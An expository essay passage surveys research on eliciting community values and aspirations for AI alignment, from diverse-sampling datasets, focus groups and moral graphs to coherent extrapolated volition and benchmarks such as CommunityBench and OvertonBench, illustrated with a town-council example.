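More randomness doesn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature varied the words without consistently widening the range of values.

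Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It takes four steps:

1. **Ask for a set.** The developer gives the model the user's prompt and tells it to write four answers that represent diverse values, without naming any values.
2. **Write the answers together.** The model produces all four in one pass, so each answer depends on the ones before it. After a secular answer, a second secular answer becomes less likely.
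3. **Separate them.** A program splits the text into four candidates.
4. **Collect choices as usual.** An annotator picks a favourite, and the developer trains on the result.

Averaged across models, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. A model that gives traditional answers 4% of the time would need more than 20 independent runs to have a 60% chance of producing at least one, and few annotators would read 20 answers carefully. The share of sets with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, so nearly half of the new sets still had none.

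The researchers then tested whether better candidates lead to better training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations between 1,500 people and various models, and produced candidates in three ways. A GPT-4o judge chose the candidate that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows how often the judge found that the trained Llama 3.3 70B expressed the value better than the original, where 50% means training had no effect. These results are for supervised fine-tuning (training on the chosen answers) followed by direct preference optimisation.

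| Value to learn | One model, independent runs | 21 models, independent runs | One model, negatively correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using 21 models hardly helped because they lean the same way. The new candidates worked much better, though not with every method. When the researchers merely put ten examples in the prompt of a smaller Llama model, it still moved away from survival values, scoring 43%.

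The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values from varied candidates, but not that people would like what it learns. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the two dimensions cover only part of what people disagree about. This limitation hardly weakens their criticism of ordinary sampling, since a method that misses such broad differences will probably miss subtler ones. It does weaken the case for their remedy, because a model instructed to give diverse answers can vary them only in ways it has learned to represent, and these may not include a community's most distinctive wish.

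Zhang and colleagues used the method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, collected in two rounds during 2025. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to begin studying individual tastes. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

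### Rules from focus groups

The Community Alignment annotators worked alone and judged by personal opinion. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind instead brought together 44 people in the United States to discuss how a chatbot should behave. The participants came from four groups with a history of marginalisation: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They met by video in eight 90-minute sessions between December 2022 and March 2023. Each session was held with only one of the groups.

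The team first asked experts on abusive speech to list themes relevant to each group. One chatbot then tried to provoke another into inappropriate replies on those themes, and the researchers selected borderline dialogues. Participants rated how appropriate each dialogue was, discussed it with a moderator, and rated it again. Two researchers turned their comments into rules. For example, when a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

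The result was 38 rules. Bergman and colleagues compared these with the rules developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that fell into six of the researchers' ten categories.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest about itself | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
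| Respects rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |

Developers choose their priorities partly for convenience. *Desired behaviors*, a review of the ethics of machine learning, quotes Anthropic researchers who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were "simple and memorable".

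The researchers had removed the most toxic dialogues to protect the participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against toxic speech, even if they cared about harm. Similarly, dialogues about stereotypes naturally prompt requests for impartiality. The developers' rules also date from 2022 and 2023, so the table doesn't describe current models.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. In one dialogue, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work had made him ineligible for a scholarship. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from pursuing higher education. In another, a chatbot blamed African Americans' underrepresentation in technology on unequal access to computers. A participant called this partly correct but said it ignored the poorer services states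 provide to Black schools. A developer following a general rule to be helpful would probably not think of either objection.

Some requests were specific to a group. Latino participants asked the chatbot not to use the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants asked it not to infer race from skin colour. But each group's set contained only 21 to 30 rules, so differences between the groups' percentages often amount to two or three rules. Participants didn't write the rules or have to agree on them. Experts in law and human rights reviewed the full set and found some conflicts with legal and human rights standards. Bergman and colleagues left the experts' advice out of the published rules so that the rules would reflect what participants had said.

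### What people say they want from AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied a larger group with less time to think. They analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in PRISM wrote when the survey asked them to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, followed by warmth and support at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

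People who asked for truth wanted different things. Most just wrote words such as "factual" or "accurate". Others wanted every side of an argument, the consensus of experts, or unpopular facts. Some of these people would like a chatbot that defers to experts, but others would see it as censoring information.

People disagreed about some traits. Of the 229 who mentioned humanlike behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people set conditions, such as avoiding aggressive language unless the user asks for it. A comparison between two answers can't record such a condition, because the annotator sees only one situation at a time.

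People may also fail to choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Users twice picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the problem could easily persist because someone who values truth will still reward a false answer if she can't tell it is false.

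The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. They scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers averaged 40 words, so people may care about values they didn't mention. For instance, nobody asked for forgiveness, but few people would think of it in the minute or so they spent on the question.

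### Do cultures want different kinds of AI?

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked what people want AI itself to be like. They analysed responses from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each respondent imagined a future AI for one of six uses, such as running a home or protecting wildlife. Respondents then rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected to it, and chose one trait from each of nine pairs.

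On five-point scales, European Americans rated control 0.49 points higher than Chinese respondents did, while Chinese respondents rated connection 1.20 points higher. African Americans fell between the two groups on connection but did not differ significantly from European Americans on control. The groups differed more sharply when choosing between traits. An AI with feelings and emotions was chosen by 82% of Chinese respondents, 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. For an AI with autonomy, the figures were 76%, 48% and 28%. Although most Chinese respondents wanted an autonomous AI, they still rated the importance of control at about 3.7 out of 5 on average.

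The Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and younger people tended to prefer more active AI. That relationship was far too weak to explain gaps this large. But the samples were small and came from online panels, so they cannot represent whole countries.

These differences could be consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found little variation between countries. They didn't survey China, and they asked people to judge everyday answers, such as wedding toasts, where preferences may have little to do with nationality. People from different cultures could agree about most answers and still disagree about whether the AI giving them should have feelings, so a developer would need to ask about both.

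### How the method of asking changes the answer

Language affects both what a model writes and who can take part in a study. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. A small Llama model's English introduction to an essay about Wikipedia mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi introduction stressed free access, neutrality and saving time. A survey that uses model-written answers could therefore offer people different choices in different languages. All the Community Alignment annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English, so a Brazilian who speaks only Portuguese could not take part.

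People may understand a word differently even when it is translated accurately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe discussions in Nigeria, Germany and Japan in which people broadly agreed that AI in education should be "accessible". Nigerian participants used the word to mean that the AI's output should be good, while German and Japanese participants meant that it should adapt to the individual. If the researchers had asked only for a rating, they could easily have counted this as agreement.

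Respondents can also take their answers from the wording of a question. The PRISM question gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of different contexts, and many respondents then said that a model should behave differently in these two contexts. Some would have thought of this anyway, but the survey can't show how many.

Pay and working conditions influence who finishes a survey and how carefully. Community Alignment annotators earned $28–90 an hour, depending on country and education, and STELA participants earned $75. Despite the pay, annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the Community Alignment software that many needed help by video call, and some never finished. Zhang and colleagues also removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. Such checks catch careless work, but they can also change the sample. Ge and colleagues excluded 34% of their Chinese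 respondents and 11% of their European Americans, though their results were the same with everyone included. Online recruitment also leaves people out. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) report in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* that 37% of the world's population has little or no internet access.

Finally, someone has to choose the topics. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to avoid politics, physical health and human rights, among other subjects, when it wrote prompts for Community Alignment. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but most of the questions that received ten or more judgments were the prepared ones, on which people probably disagree less.

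A council would make the same mistake if it asked residents to rank housing, workshops and a park when some of them wanted a library. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country and let them describe a better answer if none of the choices suited them. The council could likewise start with an open question, add the common replies to its list, and leave a blank line on the final ballot.

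## Telling aspirations apart from momentary preferences

A blank line on the ballot lets residents ask for a library, but it records only what they want on the day they vote. The council can look for evidence of their aspirations in what they choose (*revealed preferences*), what they say they want (*stated preferences*) and what they still endorse after reflection (*reflective preferences*).

The 22-year-old who taps on a video of a fight also hopes to stand for the council. Suppose in one month she opens 95 entertaining posts and five reports on council business. A program that always predicts entertainment will be right 95% of the time. The five reports are probably the best evidence of her ambition, because reading them took effort, but a program rewarded for accuracy can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. Acceptance signals such as upvotes have the same weakness. If the council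 asked her, she could state the ambition, though she might do so because her family admires public service. Reflection could test it. After learning how a councillor spends an ordinary week, she might find that she still wants the job, or that she only liked the idea of winning. But reflection takes time and usually some help, and whoever helps can influence the result.

### What two choices can predict

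Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with written statements in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants then made 13 more choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. Its accuracy was 74% when given a person's earlier choices, 71% when given the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices predicted as well as the instructions if they were between difficult pairs or pairs designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

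The participants' main difficulty was putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on a participant's 13 choices, its predictions were right 73% of the time. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% gave the agent the more accurate kind of information, which is not reliably better than chance.

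A designer who wants to predict present preferences should therefore collect a few well-chosen decisions and not rely on a written prompt alone. The result doesn't show whether this method would also capture aspirations, because the test scored agents on how well they predicted a person's next choice of the same kind. That is a sensible measure for lotteries, since few people aspire to choose lotteries differently. But if a gambler were trying to quit, an agent that had learned from his past bets would score well by placing another, while one that followed his written instruction not to bet would be marked wrong every time he lapsed.

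Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their choices differ from their statements, for example because they give too much weight to immediate rewards. The developer's training methods may then determine which one an AI agent follows. When agents had both a person's choices and their written instructions, and the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A gambler could get quite different help from the two models without knowing why.

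### Moral graphs

Some researchers have tried to build reflection into the process of asking. Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, uses an interview to find the values behind people's opinions and then has participants judge which values are wiser. It works as follows:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult message, then asks about choices the participant has made in her own life. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. If she gets stuck, it asks about someone she admires.
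2. The chatbot writes a *values card*, which has a title and a list of things she pays attention to when she chooses. The list includes only things that matter to her in themselves. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy belongs on a card.
3. A program merges cards that would direct a person's attention to the same things.
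4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If most participants who judge a move agree that it was a gain in wisdom, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.

Here, value B is "wiser" than value A in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it with other concerns. In the case of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity produces it more effectively. They judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, because a parent who moved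 from one to the other would be pursuing a different good.

In symbols, the method turns a set of scenarios S and users U into contexts C, values V and arrows, or edges, E:

(S, U) → (C, V, E)

The researchers then rank the values in each context with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. It passes part of each value's score along the arrows to the values that participants judged wiser. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D would tie on a count of direct wins, with one each. PageRank with its usual settings gives B 18% of the total score, A 34% and D 47%, because the support for A also counts towards D.

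Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans who matched the national population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three messages: the one about homework, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, or a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of January 6. The typical participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, a loop in which the judgments of wisdom contradict each other. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

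The method may also give weight to experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more judgments came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value in one scenario.

The method removes some disagreement by design, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder, and the interview led to a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for fellow Christians but objected, more than once, that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card, leaving her sincere objection out of the record.

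GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each move would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A good check would be to show another group the same stories in reverse, since a skilled writer could probably make either direction sound like growth. The researchers also found that participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%), and took this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are so vague that they fit both an abortion decision and unfinished homework without giving much guidance on either.

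The interview behind the cards relies on choices people have already made, which helps it get past slogans but makes it worse at capturing half-formed aspirations. The 22-year-old, for example, has no experience of public office to describe. An arrow comes closer to capturing an aspiration because it shows a direction in which a person might grow. However, it records what most participants consider growth in a fictional character, which may not be what the 22-year-old hopes for herself.

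### A personal reward model from a guided dialogue

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that gives each person their own reward model. The system helps a person work out what they mean by a word such as "respectful", then uses that conversation as the reward model.

The system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows her a typical recording from each. She says whether the agent behaved respectfully and why. A language model then suggests which features she seems to be using and proposes others she might have overlooked. She responds to these suggestions, and if her idea of respect has changed, she goes back over the recordings. Once her idea is stable, the system looks for a new recording τ that it finds hard to judge. Its uncertainty is

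U(τ) = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where p is the probability the model gives to each label. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.1. The system asks her about the most uncertain recording, adds her explanation to the conversation, and repeats this until no recording is very uncertain. After that, the language model judges any new behaviour by reading the whole conversation and choosing the more probable label.

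In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched an agent gather apples in an orchard divided among four owners. Between them, they defined respect using 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed on its own land or picked up rubbish before taking apples, and only one pair used the same set. The personal reward models averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue and 48% for a small neural network trained on everyone's labels together. Guessing would score 50%, because the measure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases.

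A second study asked nine people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, though with so few people the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Participants agreed with each other more than in the first study, and a network trained on 30 labelled examples per person reached 77%, whereas the dialogue used six. Guided reflection therefore seems most useful where people differ and examples are scarce. The system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model might well do better.

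The gain is also hard to interpret because participants labelled the test recordings after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The system may have been predicting ideas it had helped to create. That could still be a success if the suggestions helped people notice something they cared about. To find out, the researchers would have to check some weeks later whether participants still held their new definitions.

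### Wants that hardship has shrunk

Reflection starts from what a person already knows and thinks possible, and hardship can limit both. When people want less because of hardship, philosophers call their wants *adaptive preferences*. People with such preferences can be satisfied and still be in need, so the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look instead at a person's capabilities, meaning what she is actually able to do and be.

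Social arrangements can have the same effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. If an interviewer asked a woman what mattered to her, her answer could be sincere and thoughtful and still reflect what others had always expected of her.

Not every modest wish is adaptive, though. Some people know what a bigger house or a more demanding career would involve and don't want it, and an outsider who overrules them is imposing a different preference. One fair test is to provide the missing option temporarily. In the district that has had no library for thirty years, the council could send a mobile library for three months. If residents ignored it, their earlier silence would look more like contentment, but if they queued for it, the council would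 have found a demand that no survey could have revealed.

The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argues in *The Capacity to Aspire* that the ability to aspire is unequally distributed. Better-off people get more practice at connecting a distant hope to the steps that lead there, because they have more chances to try things and recover from failure. If a council asked residents for "your vision for the site", a resident who had dealt with architects might send two pages, while one who had never won an argument with a landlord might write "somewhere safe". A language model's summary of the replies could easily give more space to the two pages. The council should treat the difference between the replies as a difference in practice, and could give the second resident time, examples and someone to help her develop the idea.

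### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a far more ambitious proposal for dealing with preferences formed in poor conditions, which was to have an AI work out what people would want in much better ones. In the version described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider every argument, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. It would act only to the extent that it could predict that most people would want the same things under those conditions. The proposal is meant for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it.

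Extrapolation would help in the district without a library, because extrapolated residents would know what a library offers and thirty years without one would no longer limit their wishes. The AI would also avoid locking in today's moral mistakes. But nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and residents would have no way to check the result. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this approach treats people as black boxes, and prefer an explicit record of values that people can inspect and correct.

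Someone must also decide what counts as better reflection. One resident may think her wisest self would have read more science, while her neighbour may think his would have prayed more. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people in the way they would wish, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, so people will disagree about those too. Appealing to still higher-level preferences repeats the problem. The paper adds that careful reasoning might reach different conclusions in a world transformed by AI than in a world without it.

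People's extrapolated wishes might also conflict. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that humanity has a hidden common goal for an AI to discover. It notes that people react just as strongly to violations of local customs as to violations of principles that all cultures supposedly share. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that the proposal doesn't require agreement on everything, because groups with different aims can live side by side if there are enough resources. But it acknowledges that conflict may be unavoidable when there is only one apple. The town has only one site, so its residents could face the same conflict.

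Even a single person's wishes may not form a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires one, so someone could reflect perfectly and still have no preference between a career in music and one in medicine. A method of extrapolation that always picked a winner would then attribute to that person a preference they wouldn't hold. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that idealised people might also approve of well-meant deception, and proposes fixed minimum standards, such as honesty, that no extrapolated wish could override.

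On Callard's account of aspiration, a person comes to grasp a value partly by working to pursue it. An AI that calculated where she would end up and took her straight there might therefore give her a career without the understanding that made it worth wanting.

### How AI changes the aspirations it measures

All these methods assume that people have aspirations to measure before the system arrives. But a conversation averaging 16 minutes changed what some of Blair and colleagues' participants meant by respect, and many people now talk to AI systems every day. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) describes how such conversations could affect what people hope for. A staircase affords climbing to someone who can walk but not to someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, shared images, stories and concepts have *aspirational affordances*: they make some futures easier for a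 particular person to imagine and others harder.

Films and advertisements have always had this effect. Fazelpour and Magnani think AI deserves special attention because it adapts to each user in private conversations, which the public can't discuss the way it discusses a television programme. Writers, advertisers and designers also use AI, so it influences people who never open a chatbot. Since a few companies' models produce so much of this material, an odd pattern in one model can spread widely.

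They call the resulting damage *aspirational harm*, a loss of the ideas and images people need to imagine realistic possibilities for themselves. It can occur even when no one is insulted or denied a job. For instance, a careers chatbot might encourage girls to go into engineering and show them more women engineers, but always describe the same kind of success, a resilient woman who thrives among men.

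Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E, through ChatGPT, for pictures of Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. Iranian schoolgirls had recently joined protests against compulsory hijab. The images showed holographic tablets, drones and green buildings, but kept the existing social rules. In one case, the system had expanded the short request into a longer prompt that gave the girls hijabs with interactive displays. This was an informal test of one system and didn't measure effects on viewers, but it shows how a default can leave out the change that people are demanding.

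Direct evidence that digital systems influence people's long-term aspirations is still thin, but there is better evidence that they influence people in other ways. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. They also cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made it more similar across the group.

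Kanwal and Tran propose to treat this influence as something to control. In their model, a person's preferences θ and beliefs b change over time along with the state of the world x, and all three depend on what the AI does (a) and how it presents things (m):

(x, θ, b) at t+1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at t)

The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from the probabilities on the right. To limit the influence, a designer compares people's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as no AI at all:

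Δ(t) = distance between E[θ(t)] under π and E[θ(t)] under π₀

One limit applies to the gap Δ(t) at every step, and another to the sum of the gaps. Suppose the council randomly gives half its residents an AI planning assistant and the other half a printed leaflet. After a month, average support for a library is 58 out of 100 with the assistant and 50 with the leaflet. After two months, it is 62 and 51. The gaps are 8 and 11, for a total of 19. With limits of 10 for any month and 15 in total, the assistant would exceed both.

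The calculation doesn't measure whether the influence was good. If the assistant had accurately explained what libraries offer, it might have freed residents from an adaptive preference, and the limit would have preserved the effects of thirty years of neglect. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention has this problem. They also require that the AI not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, and that people endorse the path they took when they look back on it. Endorsement is weak evidence by itself, because a system that changed someone thoroughly enough would also win her approval. A still stricter rule would allow only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction always passes that test, so an AI following the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

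A designer can't remove the feedback but can make it visible and easier to resist. The simplest step is to record people's answers before they see any AI suggestions, and to keep those answers unchanged beside the later ones. Suggestions should also differ in substance. For example, an image tool asked about 2040 could offer one future with new technology and another with new laws. The council could publish the assistant's typical suggestions so that residents can debate them in public. It shouldn't train the assistant to maximise users' later satisfaction, because the assistant could raise satisfaction by changing the users.

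The designer also needs to ask people again after they have gone a few months without the assistant. By then the 22-year-old might have forgotten a plan that the assistant made sound exciting, or she might have started going to council meetings on her own.

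## Building a model of a community and testing whether it matches

The council now has forum threads, survey answers and interview notes, but none of them cover a new proposal such as workshops with flats above. Residents would soon stop answering if the council surveyed them every time the architects changed a drawing. A community model is built from the evidence already collected, and an adviser can consult it between surveys.

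### Four ways to represent a community

| Form | What goes in | What comes out | Data needed | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written profile | A description of the community, placed in the prompt | An answer that takes the description into account | A few documents or threads | Stereotypes |
| Predicted distribution | A question, its options and a description of the population | A percentage for each option | Real survey answers, at least for checking | Hidden errors about subgroups and rare answers |
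| Reward model for a person or group | A prompt and a possible answer | A score for how much they would approve | Many judgments from each person or group | Too few judgments from small groups |
| Fine-tuned model | A prompt | An answer like those the community writes | A large body of the community's own text or choices | Overweights active members; needs retraining |

A profile is the easiest to make and change, because the language model stays the same. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) built profiles of Reddit communities by having GPT-4o summarise the 50 most upvoted posts from each into statements about its shared values. Models matched communities better with these summaries than with basic facts about the community, and better still with the raw conversations. A council should therefore keep the original conversations as well as the summary.

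Profiles that only name a group are riskier. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a demographic phrase can trigger an exaggerated association. A model given a profile of a 70-year-old homeowner may oppose all new building, regardless of what the town's older homeowners want.

Predicted distributions are easier to check because the council can compare the percentages with a real survey. Training a model on survey data improves its predictions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 3,362 questions with answers broken down by subgroup. This cut the gap between predictions and people's answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and the gains carried over to new surveys and new groups.

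A reward model can score any proposal, not just those on a fixed list. The council could use the Bradley–Terry model to fit one reward model to each group's comparisons, or one to each resident's. The upvote predictors that Goyal and colleagues trained could score proposals for a Reddit community.

Small groups are difficult to model this way. Suppose that five tenants over 65 give workshops an average score of 70 out of 100, while the town's average is 40. With only five people, the difference could be chance. A common remedy, *partial pooling*, blends the two averages:

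group estimate = (n × group average + k × town average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group and k sets how much weight the estimate gives to the town as a whole. With k = 15, the estimate is 47.5. Pooling makes the estimate steadier, but if a minority really does differ from the rest of the town, it also moves the minority's estimate towards everyone else's. Some systems look for clusters in the judgments instead of choosing groups in advance. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a cluster that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real social group.

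Fine-tuning builds a community's habits into the model itself, as density-based training did for the support groups. Lin and Wei trained a small model on their Reddit data and found that it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model given only demographic descriptions. A council that copied *Modular Pluralism* would have to decide which communities get their own small model, because the general model that draws on these can't recover a view missing from all the small models.

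All four forms also go out of date, which brings the risk of lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues simulated.

### Measuring the match

Total variation distance is a simple measure of how far a model's predicted answers are from a community's real ones. If P(y) is the share of people who choose option y and Q(y) is the model's share, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The result runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. In the town, 45% of residents put housing first, 35% a park and 20% workshops. Suppose a model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The differences are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.70. The formula halves this total because each misplaced answer counts twice, once where it is extra and once where it is missing. The result is 0.35, which means 35 of every 100 predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the residents' answers.

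A distance means little without a baseline. A model with no information about the town that assigned one-third to each option would score 0.13, far better than 0.35.

A model can score perfectly for a whole town and still be badly wrong about groups within it. Suppose half the residents rent and half own their homes, and that 80% of renters but only 20% of owners would accept flats above the workshops. A model that swaps these two figures still predicts 50% support overall, so its distance is 0 for the whole town but 0.6 for each group. A council relying on it would try to reassure renters, when most of the opposition is among owners. Wu and Bodhwani use the same figures to show that an accurate total doesn't guarantee accurate parts.

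A model's predictions can also miss rare answers. If a group splits 70/20/10 and the model predicts 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the prediction leaves out the answer given by one person in ten.

Checking a model against ever smaller groups eventually stops helping. If a city survey reaches only 12 tenants over 65 and they are evenly divided, the typical chance error in the result is about 14 percentage points, so a model's prediction could differ from the survey and still be right.

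To test a profile, the council should compare the group's real answers with the model's answers, both with and without the profile. The profile is useful only if it brings the model's answers closer to the group's. The test should include questions on which groups agree, since a model that shows differences there is stereotyping.

By 2023, OpinionQA had compared language models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with Americans' answers, and GlobalOpinionQA had extended the approach to more than 60 countries. The models they tested are long obsolete, but newer studies still use their questions.

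### CommunityBench and OvertonBench

CommunityBench contains 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a community's profile, a post and about four replies, and asked which reply the community preferred. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did best at 40%, followed by GPT-4o at 39%.

The models also had to predict how the community's approval was divided among the replies. DeepSeek-R1's percentages were closest to the real ones, so a council that looked only at this measure would have chosen it. Yet it picked out the most popular reply only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It may have predicted nearly equal shares, which would keep its percentages close to the real ones without identifying a favourite.

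In another task, models had to identify a community from a list, given how it had divided its approval. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the approval figures and left only the text. It was mostly relying on topic, much as anyone could guess that a post about sourdough came from a baking forum.

Models did worse on small communities than on popular ones. The correct answers are also uncertain, because Reddit shows only upvotes minus downvotes. A score of 5 could mean 10 votes for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the number of each. Current models may well perform better than these older ones, but a good result could still come from recognising topics.

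To build OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked people whether models' answers represented them (*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 2025). They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 contested questions with a short opinion and rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). Participants also voted on each other's opinions, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike, treating each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group gives it an average rating of at least 4.

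A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer covering only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which counts people instead of viewpoints, would give it 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, always satisfying only the largest group would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. So the models' answers often failed to satisfy even the most common viewpoint. This may be partly because members of a large group rate the same answer differently, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

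The score favours long answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that it rises whenever an answer adds a viewpoint, even though one group's view may put off another and long answers are harder to read. Models can also cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief, as *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found. A council's adviser might therefore describe all three plans to the clerk but give a narrower answer to a resident who mentions wanting a park.

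### When one model judges another

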